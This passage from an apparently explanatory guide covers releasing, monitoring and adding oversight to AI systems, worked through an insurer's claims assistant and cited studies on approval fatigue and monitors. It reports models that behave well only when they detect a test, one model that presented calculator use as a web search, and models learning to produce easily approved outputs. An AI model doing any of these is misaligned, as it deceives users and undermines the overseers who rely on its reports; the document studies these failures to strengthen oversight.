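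A developer can let staff learn from using a model where failures would be visible and reversible, and require strong evidence beforehand where they would be neither. Employees might first use a new model on copies of the company's code, with no internet connection and no ability to change live systems. The developer could then add permissions one at a time, each after enough monitored sessions and a successful drill in stopping the model. Work that could cause severe harm outside the company, such as testing a model's ability to attack computer systems, would need strong evidence that the model can be contained before the first session, because even one failure would be unacceptable.

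## Approving a system for release

Developers of frontier models may need a release gate before their own staff use a model. For most other organisations, the main gate comes just before a system starts to affect customers. By then, an insurer building a claims assistant, for example, has spent most of its budget and promised a launch date, so stopping would be painful. A gate this late is useful only if the insurer learns something new about the assistant and someone is free to act on it.

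### How the gate works

The gate has seven steps, and any of them can turn into a formality.

| Step | What the insurer does | Sign of a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Sets the pass marks before anyone sees results | The team lowers a pass mark after a poor result |
| Evidence | Tests the version it will release, on its own claims | The file contains only the supplier's figures |
| Independent challenge | Asks people outside the project to look for reasons to wait | The challengers read a summary and test nothing |
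| Decision | Has one named person approve, refuse or postpone, with written reasons | Nobody can say who approved the system |
| Conditions | States which claims, how many a day and which model version the approval covers | The approval has no limits and no end date |
| Limited rollout | Starts with a small share of claims | The assistant handles everything on the first day |
| Way back | Practises returning the work to handlers | The plan exists only on paper |

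Suppose the insurer sets three pass marks. Reviewers must catch at least 75% of seeded errors in a test, staff must be able to stop the assistant within ten minutes, and the 9,000 recommendations a day that nobody reviews must include no more than nine serious errors. The insurer defines a serious error as refusing a valid claim or underpaying it by more than 500 euros. It also needs a rule for cases where there is too little evidence to judge, because otherwise finding no problems will count as a pass even if hardly anyone looked.

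The head of claims, who is already responsible for the assistant's results, is the natural choice to decide on its release but also has a savings target to meet. The insurer could give the challengers a veto, but people who are blamed for accidents and never for delays will probably refuse too often. A reasonable compromise is to let the head of claims decide but require a written answer to every objection, and to give the challengers a veto only over the highest-risk systems.

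In British finance, approving a system for release can have personal consequences for managers. According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, could take action against the responsible managers if failures in managing technology changes continue.

### Approval boards for ordinary software

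Many companies already require software changes to be approved by a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the software. The 2019 *State of DevOps Report*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, found that approval by an outside board or senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

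According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier than small ones. After a failure, managers often add more approvals, which makes the batches even larger. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that teams use automated tests to find faults, and that people give extra attention to high-risk changes.

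The 2019 report used a survey that asked people who work with software about their own organisations, so it can't establish whether slow approval caused the poor performance. Organisations with fragile software may have more failures and add approvals in response. Finding no link between outside review and fewer failures also doesn't prove that outside review never prevents a failure.

The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The regulator collected figures and questionnaires from 23 firms, seven of them insurers. It scored each firm on how often its changes caused incidents, how severe the incidents were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed. It then grouped firms with similar scores and looked for practices that the best performers had in common.

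| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards provide much assurance, and suggested that many work more like "flight control", coordinating changes.

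A high approval rate, like a claims reviewer's low rejection rate, doesn't by itself show that a board is ineffective. If 4 in 100 major changes would cause an incident, even a board with perfect foresight would approve the other 96. Teams may also withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, which raises the approval rate. The higher failure rate of major changes isn't evidence against the boards either, because major changes are riskier to begin with. A firm could learn more by having board members write down how likely each change is to fail and comparing their forecasts with what happens. If the changes they rated as riskier fail no more often than the rest, the board isn't identifying risk.

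The incident data on emergency changes is also hard to interpret. These changes often get quicker checks, yet they caused new incidents slightly less often than other changes. Staff may take more care in an emergency. Alternatively, the FCA points out, firms may already have had an incident open for the problem they were fixing, and so may not have recorded a further failure as a new one.

### What the FCA found in favour of governance

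The FCA also found that firms did better if their arrangements for governing technology change had been in place for more than a year. Perhaps people get better at a procedure with practice. If so, the insurer should try its release gate on a low-risk system first, so that the participants have some experience before they judge the claims assistant.

Poor results could also have led firms to change their governance. A firm may replace its arrangements after a serious failure, so new arrangements would go with poor results even if they were better than the old ones. The most successful firms also had less outdated technology and spent a large share of their IT budgets on change, and 23 firms are too few to separate these influences reliably. The finding is about how long a firm had had its arrangements, so it doesn't show whether oversight should start early or late in each project.

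DORA and the FCA agree that small, frequent releases are associated with fewer problems. They agree less about DevOps, where the same people develop software and keep it running. The FCA found a slightly higher failure rate among firms that reported using DevOps for more of their work, but considered its sample too small to be conclusive.

These findings apply only partly to AI. DORA's alternative to outside approval depends on finding bad changes quickly, which is easy when a payment page stops working and customers complain within minutes. But if an AI system misreads an insurance policy and wrongly refuses a claim, the error is hard to find because the refusal looks just like a correct one, and it may never enter the failure statistics. A colleague can also read 20 changed lines of code, but can't predict what a new model will do by reading its weights.

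The insurer could therefore rely on a colleague's review and automated tests for a new screen layout. For a first release or a new model, someone also has to test how the system behaves. DORA's advice about small batches still applies. If the insurer replaces the model, rewrites its instructions and raises the payment limit on the same day, and errors then rise, it won't know which change caused the increase.

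### Effective challenge in banks

American bank supervisors ask for a more demanding outside check. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered statistical models banks use for tasks such as credit scoring. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

The revised guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough influence to get the model changed. A change advisory board may have the influence but lack the knowledge, because, as DORA warns, people far removed from a change might not understand its implications.

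A validator examines a model's design, assumptions and data, and compares its outputs with real outcomes, generally before the model is first used. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, the agencies advise it to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The agencies consider the rigour of the review more important than the validators' place in the organisation. An insurer without a validation department could follow this advice by borrowing an experienced adjuster and a data analyst from another part of the business.

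The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It would not formally apply to a system like the claims assistant, though a bank that wanted to release one would find its principles useful.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for these newer systems. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests that more serious consequences may call for more independent validation and more direct human oversight. It bases risk on what a system can do to people and money. For example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework mentions approval at important stages and assessment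 before deployment, but it does not create new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. ("Super Intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI.)

The supervisors drew on long experience with banks but don't report how many failures validation has prevented. Hospitals provide more direct evidence of what validation can find.

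### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

The researchers used AUC to measure how well the model ranked patients by risk. AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*.

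Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. According to a press summary from NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. That 18% is about 6,900 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

Much of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was not the clinically meaningful one. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so some of its alerts may have reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. An insurer could have the same trouble with a supplier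 that counts every refusal as correct unless the claimant appeals. The insurer should define an error itself before asking for an error rate.

Later tests of the original model confirmed the problem. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even with an accurate average, some hospitals would have misjudged how well the model worked for them.

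In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alert set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

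Version 2 was clearly better, but hospitals still need to test it locally before adopting it. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

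The choice of measure can also change the decision. When each patient is counted once, between an eighth and a quarter of those flagged had sepsis, but staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours. Reviewers who looked only at the AUC could approve a system whose alerts exhaust the nurses.

Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently, without alerting staff, because alerts may influence which patients doctors test and treat for sepsis. They couldn't, because the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care. This is a good reason to test a system before release, when an organisation can still compare it with the work people do without it.

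### Replaying past conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test its successor on real past cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's answer and has the new model write its own. It then searches the new answers for unwanted behaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur after release.

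The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It registered predictions in advance for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covering 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using tools. It made the predictions for other models retrospectively.

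The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. For behaviours that became much more or less common with a new model, the method still did better than the difficult test prompts OpenAI uses for launch decisions, and better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

Another advantage of simulated conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the traditional ones and then misbehave with customers.

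The method would also have revealed a new problem before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Ordinary conversations produced this behaviour, so nobody had to write a test for it in advance.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if a certain failure occurs in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 answers, and the simulation gives an estimate of 5. With a typical error, the true rate would be between about 3 and 8, which is acceptable. With a tenfold error, it could be 50. The developer should therefore require estimates well below the limit, or investigate further when an estimate is close to it.

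The simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a failure that rare could happen up to 500 times a day. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial testing for rare and severe harms. People may also use a more capable model for new purposes that old conversations can't fully represent, though most of the error in the study came from imperfect simulation.

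Agents are harder to test this way because replaying their actions could change live systems. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used coding agents. When that model had enough information about the original session, an automated judge could hardly tell simulated sessions from real ones.

Independent challengers usually don't have a developer's private conversations. When OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could therefore make a rougher but still useful check of the developer's figures.

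### The insurer's silent trial

The insurer can replay old claims in the same way, and then run a silent trial on new ones, in which the assistant makes recommendations while handlers settle the claims as usual. The handlers don't see the recommendations, so they can't copy them, and the assistant's mistakes don't affect anyone.

Suppose the insurer picks 300 claims at random from those that nobody will review after launch. An experienced adjuster checks the assistant's recommendation on each and finds no serious errors. The 3 ÷ n rule for test sessions without a failure puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 1%. At that rate, the 9,000 unreviewed recommendations made each day would include 90 serious errors.

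The true number may be much lower, but the trial can't rule out 90. An assistant that made 18 serious errors a day, a rate of 0.2%, would have a 55% chance of making none in 300 claims. The trial therefore doesn't show that the assistant meets the insurer's limit of nine.

In general, to show with 95% confidence that N recommendations a day contain no more than a serious errors, the insurer needs about

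3 × N ÷ a

checked claims without a serious error. The table assumes 3 minutes per check at 40 euros an hour.

| Claims checked, with no serious error | Serious errors a day that the trial can't rule out | Checking time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 15 hours | 600 euros |
| 3,000 | 9 | 150 hours | 6,000 euros |
| 27,000 | 1 | 1,350 hours | 54,000 euros |

The insurer can save much of this time because the handlers have already decided the same claims. If the assistant's decisions differ seriously from theirs on 2% of 3,000 claims, an adjuster can study those 60 in 8 hours, at 8 minutes each. This would miss any mistake that both made, so the adjuster should also check a random sample of the claims on which the handlers and the assistant agreed.

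If the adjuster finds one serious error in the 300 claims, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 140 serious errors a day. If the insurer then corrects the cause, the corrected assistant is a new version. It needs to be tested on new claims that nobody used to fix it, and the other 299 claims do not count as a pass.

A larger sample doesn't help with kinds of claim that never appear in it. A trial in June won't include claims for frozen pipes, so the insurer has to add old winter claims. Claimants may also behave differently once the assistant is in use. If they learn that a single photograph is enough for an instant payment, some will send misleading ones.

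Waiting for approval costs the insurer more than checking claims. With nine reviewers, the assistant would save a net 617 hours a day, worth about 25,000 euros. Checking 3,000 claims costs about a quarter of that. But if the approval board meets once a month and a finished file waits ten working days on average, the insurer loses about 250,000 euros and learns nothing from the delay. The insurer would do better to check more claims and have the named person decide as soon as the results are ready.

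### Starting small and keeping a way back

Even a good trial leaves some uncertainty, so the insurer can begin by using the system on a fraction of its claims. Software companies call this a canary deployment. In the FCA's example, the new version handles 10% of the traffic while the old one handles the rest, and the new version's share increases as confidence in it grows.

The insurer can base the size of the rollout on its evidence. After finding no serious errors in 300 claims, it might let the assistant make 900 unreviewed recommendations a day. At the upper bound of a 1% error rate, that would mean nine serious errors a day, the insurer's agreed limit. To stay within it, the daily number of unreviewed recommendations should be no more than three times the number of claims checked without a serious error. The insurer could move to 3,000 a day after 1,000 such checks and to all 9,000 after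 3,000. If it finds a serious error, it has to recalculate the upper bound before expanding.

If the insurer chooses the first 10% of claims at random, it can also compare their complaints and payments with those of claims that handlers settle. Choosing only the easiest claims would be safer for the first claimants, but the insurer would learn little about how the system handles the rest.

The approval should cover only the model version that the insurer tested. Most firms in the FCA's review did not effectively track changes by outside suppliers, and participants said that suppliers often don't tell customers about these changes. The insurer's contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, because otherwise the insurer could use a model it has never approved.

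Firms in the FCA's workshops stressed that it was important to have a tested plan for reversing a change, including what to tell customers and which other channels they can use. Going back to an older version of the software doesn't correct decisions the new one has already made, so the insurer's plan also has to include finding the affected claims, reopening them and writing to the claimants.

The insurer can lose the ability to return to human claims handling without anyone deciding to give it up. At a tenth of full volume, switching off the assistant adds about 67 hours of work a day for handlers, which they can probably absorb, so this is a good time to practise switching it off. At full volume it adds 667 hours a day, enough to occupy 111 people. If the insurer has moved those people to other jobs by then, it can still switch off the assistant but can't settle the claims. The approval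 should therefore state how many trained handlers the insurer must be able to call on, and require a new decision before the number falls below that.

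## Monitoring, adjusting and adding oversight after release

Before release, an insurer can test its claims assistant on one set of claims, with reviewers who are new to the work checking the results. Within a few months, the claims, the reviewers and how people use the assistant may all have changed.

An AI assistant that handles insurance claims can become less accurate even if nobody changes its software, because the claims themselves can change. A chain of garages might redesign its invoices so that the assistant reads the labour cost as the total, or a storm might double the price of roof tiles. Gaube and colleagues list this loss of accuracy, called model drift, among the risks of AI in use.

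Staff also find new uses for the assistant. On a busy day, handlers might run injury claims through it, although the insurer excluded those claims when it planned the system.

Reviewers get used to the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents producing more than their overseers can properly examine. This can begin long before a failure gets through, so an insurer that tests its reviewers only after an incident may have had weak oversight for months.

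### A routine with owners and triggers

The insurer needs several measures, because each misses something. Every measure also needs an owner and a trigger, a result that obliges the owner to act. (The thresholds are invented.)

| Measure | Owner | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate, every week | Head of claims | Less than half, or more than double, the rate that tests predict |
| Seeded errors, four a day | Data analyst | Reviewers catch fewer than 26 of the last 40 |
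| Random sample of 200 unreviewed claims a day | Head of claims, with the data analyst | An error rate above 4%, or four serious errors, in a week |
| Complaints, every week | Compliance officer | Three justified complaints about the same kind of mistake in a month |
| Review after each change | Head of claims | Any new model, new instructions or new type of claim |

People will learn to ignore a trigger that goes off too easily. At the insurer's limit of nine serious errors a day among 9,000 unreviewed claims, a week's sample of 1,000 would contain one serious error on average, and four or more in only about one week in 50. A team that catches 75% of seeded errors on average would catch fewer than 26 out of 40 about one time in 20.

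BCG suggests telling reviewers when they have missed a seeded error, as a reminder to stay alert. It warns that too many of these tests reduce the time the system saves, and too few have little effect. Four a day take the insurer's reviewers only 12 minutes. The software has to cancel any seeded errors they miss, or the insurer will send a real claimant the wrong payment.

Forty seeded errors are enough to judge the team as a whole but not individual reviewers, because each of the nine will see only four or five. At this rate, it would take 90 working days for every reviewer to see 40.

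Complaints are easy to count, but they come late and only from people who notice a mistake, so a month without complaints is weak evidence that the assistant is accurate. Three complaints about the same kind of error are a good reason to search for more errors like it.

After changing models, the insurer should repeat its release tests and start new records for each measure. If it averages the old model's results with the new one's, a sudden rise in errors may take weeks to show.

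### When reviewers reject too little

Suppose the insurer corrected many faults before release, and its tests now predict that 80 of the 1,000 recommendations reviewed each day (8%) are wrong. After release, reviewers reject 20 a day. If the prediction is right and all 20 rejections are correct, reviewers miss 60 errors a day.

BCG gives a similar example, in which a company expects 20% of answers to be wrong but reviewers flag only 5%. BCG says the likely cause is automation bias, time pressure or another weakness in the oversight. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the 20% estimate could also be too high.

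The insurer's seeded errors seem to support the reviewers, who catch 24 of 40, or 60%. If the reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, their 20 correct rejections mean there are only about 33 real errors a day. With just 40 tests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 75%, which would mean between 27 and 44 real errors. So chance in the seeded test can't explain the whole gap between 33 and 80.

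Errors may be rarer in use than the tests predicted, perhaps because the test claims were unusually difficult. Or the seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones, for example because the seeded errors are wrong sums and the real ones are misread policy clauses.

The insurer can check which reading is right by having an experienced adjuster review 300 randomly chosen approved claims. The adjuster should decide each claim before seeing what the assistant and the reviewer decided.

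| | Errors are rarer than predicted | Seeded errors are easier to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors a day | 33 | 80 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 25% |
| Errors that pass each day | 13 | 60 |
| Errors the adjuster should find in 300 approved claims | About 4 | About 18 |

At 8 minutes a claim, the recheck takes 40 hours and costs 1,600 euros. The result may fall between the two predictions. In general, if reviewers correctly reject R of N claims and the adjuster finds a share s of errors among the approved ones, the number of real errors is about

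R + (N − R) × s.

If the adjuster finds 10 errors in 300, the insurer has about 53 real errors a day, and its reviewers catch 38% of them. Both readings would then be partly true. The insurer can reuse the errors the adjuster found as its next seeded errors.

The insurer should worry about its reviewers even if errors turn out to be rare. In the test before release, reviewers using the better screen caught 80% of seeded errors and wrongly rejected 6% of correct recommendations. At those rates they would reject about 120 of the 1,000 claims a day. They now reject only 20, so they have apparently become more reluctant to reject anything.

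### Approval fatigue and lost skill

People who have to approve one action after another tend to stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a long series of individual commands.

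Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to justify asking users for fewer approvals. Even so, the catch rate for an obviously dangerous command was only 13.6%, and better motivation would have to raise it enormously to make user approval a reliable safeguard.

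A change over months is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
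| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Over roughly the same period, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The proposed changes weren't getting smaller either. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, so Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers inspected the code less carefully.

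But reviewers mostly comment on faults, and better code has fewer of them. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. In their statistical model, approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which suggests that improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. The insurer can settle the question for its own reviewers by deliberately adding errors to the code and counting how many they catch, which the researchers couldn't do in other people's projects.

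Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond tiredness, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice but must still handle the rare and difficult cases. A reviewer who has approved recommendations for two years may not have settled a complicated fire claim in that time.

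Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast people's skills decline. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This is weak evidence about the effects on experienced claims adjusters.

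Their remedies are still worth trying, since several are cheap. Breaks, rotation between tasks, audits and seeded errors don't depend on a tired person's judgement. Reviewers can also practise without the AI. If each of the insurer's nine reviewers settled claims by hand for a tenth of their time, the insurer would need about one more reviewer, and would keep some people who could take over if the assistant stopped working.

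Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take. If the time falls while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. A reviewer who knows about the timer can also easily defeat it by leaving a file open and looking away. The insurer could reduce both problems by recording times only for the whole team and relying more on seeded errors.

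Sending more claims to tired reviewers can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of a reviewer who pays less attention with each request, not on a study of real people. Suppose the insurer's riskiest 1,000 claims contain 80 errors, and the next 1,000 contain 20. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors in the first group stop 48 a day. If the insurer gives them both groups without adding staff, and their catch rate drops to 40%, they stop only 40 of the 100 errors.

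Careless approvals can also affect the model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often train systems on people's reactions. If a supplier treats every approval as a sign of a good answer, the model may learn to produce recommendations that are easy to approve. The insurer should therefore send its supplier only decisions that an adjuster has rechecked.

### Moving from approval to monitoring

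If approval catches little, the insurer may do better to put a human on the loop for some claims, letting the assistant act while a person monitors the results. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as defence, banking, aviation and insurance. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives an AI system should match the organisation's ability to check, contain and trace what the system does, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates needless work.

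One developer of crew-planning software for airlines found AI most valuable in recovering from disruptions, where results appear within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where they take weeks. Bosch and colleagues note that learning from outcomes works poorly when failures are silent or a single failure is catastrophic. For the insurer, wrong refusals are silent failures.

Another interviewee described engineers who gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating their controlled tests. In a later trial in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and set off its emergency stop, which worked. The engineers had treated evidence about the old level of autonomy as if it applied to the new one.

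The insurer could stop requiring approval for a type of claim when it meets four conditions:

- Staff can find and reverse a mistake before it does much harm.
- Rechecks by an adjuster, not just a low rejection rate, show few errors in that type of claim.
- Someone has practised switching off that type of claim separately.
- The insurer has repeated its tests with the new permissions.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims reviewed each day are recommendations to pay in full, and only four of those are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of errors, so no longer requiring their approval for these claims lets through 2.4 more errors a day but frees 10 hours of their time. If they spend two of those hours checking a sample of 40 and the rest on the other 800 claims, they have 3.6 minutes for each of the 800 instead of 3. If those 800 contain 76 errors and the extra time raises the catch rate from 60% to 65%,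 reviewers catch 3.8 more errors a day. The insurer then has slightly fewer errors overall, though a larger share of them are overpayments. If the extra time doesn't improve the catch rate, the change slightly increases errors.

Users of Claude Code tend to make the same change on their own as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data from February 2026 reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic says this is because they have stopped approving each step and now intervene when something goes wrong.

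The data show how people choose to supervise, but not whether their choice is safe. More interruptions could mean that experienced users watch closely, or just that an agent working alone makes more mistakes that need correcting. According to Anthropic's text, as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), the default setting required approval for every action. Some of the change may therefore come from users who had wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and later found the setting that allowed it.

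By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the tool not to ask again about certain commands. People can stop using an approval step that annoys them without any decision by management. The insurer should check whether its reviewers have found a similar shortcut, such as approving a whole page of claims at once.

In Anthropic's auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its plans since August, a second AI system replaces human approval by checking each action and blocking the risky ones. In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught. Adding human approval to the system's check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

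Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

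### Tightening again

A move towards autonomy is safer if it reverses automatically when problems appear, because nobody has to admit a mistake or win an argument first. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. But the decisions then go to the same people who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They may do better after a run of blocked actions has warned them that something is wrong, though the experiment didn't test this.

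The insurer can make oversight quicker to add than to remove. The data analyst, the compliance officer and the head of claims could each restore human approval for a type of claim on the day a trigger goes off. Only the head of claims could remove it, in writing, after a corrected version has passed the tests on new claims.

Suppose a week's sample contains four serious errors, all in claims for burst pipes. The assistant handles 300 of those claims a day, so approving them all would take 15 hours a day and three reviewers. The insurer can plan for that, but not for approving all 9,000 unreviewed claims, which would take 450 hours a day and 75 reviewers. If it no longer trusts the assistant at all, it has to send some types of claim back to handlers or let claimants wait.

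Gaube and colleagues point out that systemic oversight can change the task, the people or the organisation as well as the AI. Some triggers call for one of these other changes. If reviewers miss seeded errors because a surge of claims after a storm leaves them 1.6 minutes for each, they need more time or more colleagues, and sending them more claims would be a mistake.

### Adding oversight to a system already in use

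Some organisations discover that they have an AI system with no real oversight. Adding oversight later takes five steps: finding the systems, stopping or limiting the risky ones, reviewing everything for a time, re-examining past decisions, and redesigning the work.

Suppose the insurer learns that its travel team has used an AI tool for two years. The tool decides 400 claims a day and refuses 60 of them, and nobody checks its decisions. The insurer should first find out whether other teams have done the same. It will probably find more tools by checking supplier invoices and login records, and by promising not to punish anyone who comes forward, than by sending out a questionnaire.

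It should then limit the harm without waiting to understand the cause. Stopping only the refusals would leave handlers 60 claims a day, which takes two people at 12 minutes a claim, while stopping the whole tool would delay every traveller's payment. Each day of waiting adds 60 refusals that someone may have to reopen. In the Robodebt case, the Australian government waited almost three years after heavy public criticism began.

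For the next four weeks, the insurer could have people check the tool's decision on every claim before it takes effect. At 3 minutes per claim, this would take four reviewers a combined 20 hours a day. By the end they will have seen 8,000 claims, enough to show which kinds the tool gets wrong. The insurer should set an end date and use seeded errors throughout, because reviewing every claim wears people out.

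Meanwhile, the past refusals still stand. Over two years of 250 working days each, the tool has refused 30,000 claims. If an adjuster rechecks a random sample of 600 and finds that 30 of them, or 5%, were wrongly refused, the total number of wrong refusals is probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Rechecking all 30,000 at 8 minutes each would take 4,000 hours and cost 160,000 euros.

The sample may show a cheaper way. Suppose 24 of the 30 mistakes concern missed connections, which make up a fifth of all refusals.

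| Group | Past refusals | Wrong refusals, estimated | Cost of rechecking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed connections | 6,000 | 1,200 | 32,000 euros |
| Everything else | 24,000 | 300 | 128,000 euros |

The insurer can recheck every missed-connection claim and find most of the wrongly refused claimants for a fifth of the cost. It still owes something to the other 300. It could write to everyone in the second group and offer a review, although some will ignore the letter or have thrown away their receipts. If the tool stored no documents, the insurer will also have to ask claimants in the first group for theirs.

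The insurer knows enough to redesign the work only at that point. Redesigning the tool in the first week would have meant guessing at the cause. Now it might keep the tool for payments, permanently leave missed connections to handlers, and send the other refusals to reviewers.

### Amazon after its outages

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). What followed resembles a retrofit, but reporters and the company disagree about part of it.

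The Financial Times reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this, both in Rogelberg (2026), *‘Proceed with caution’*, and in its own statement, so the rule is not an established example of added oversight. Amazon's statement also says that only one of the incidents at issue involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

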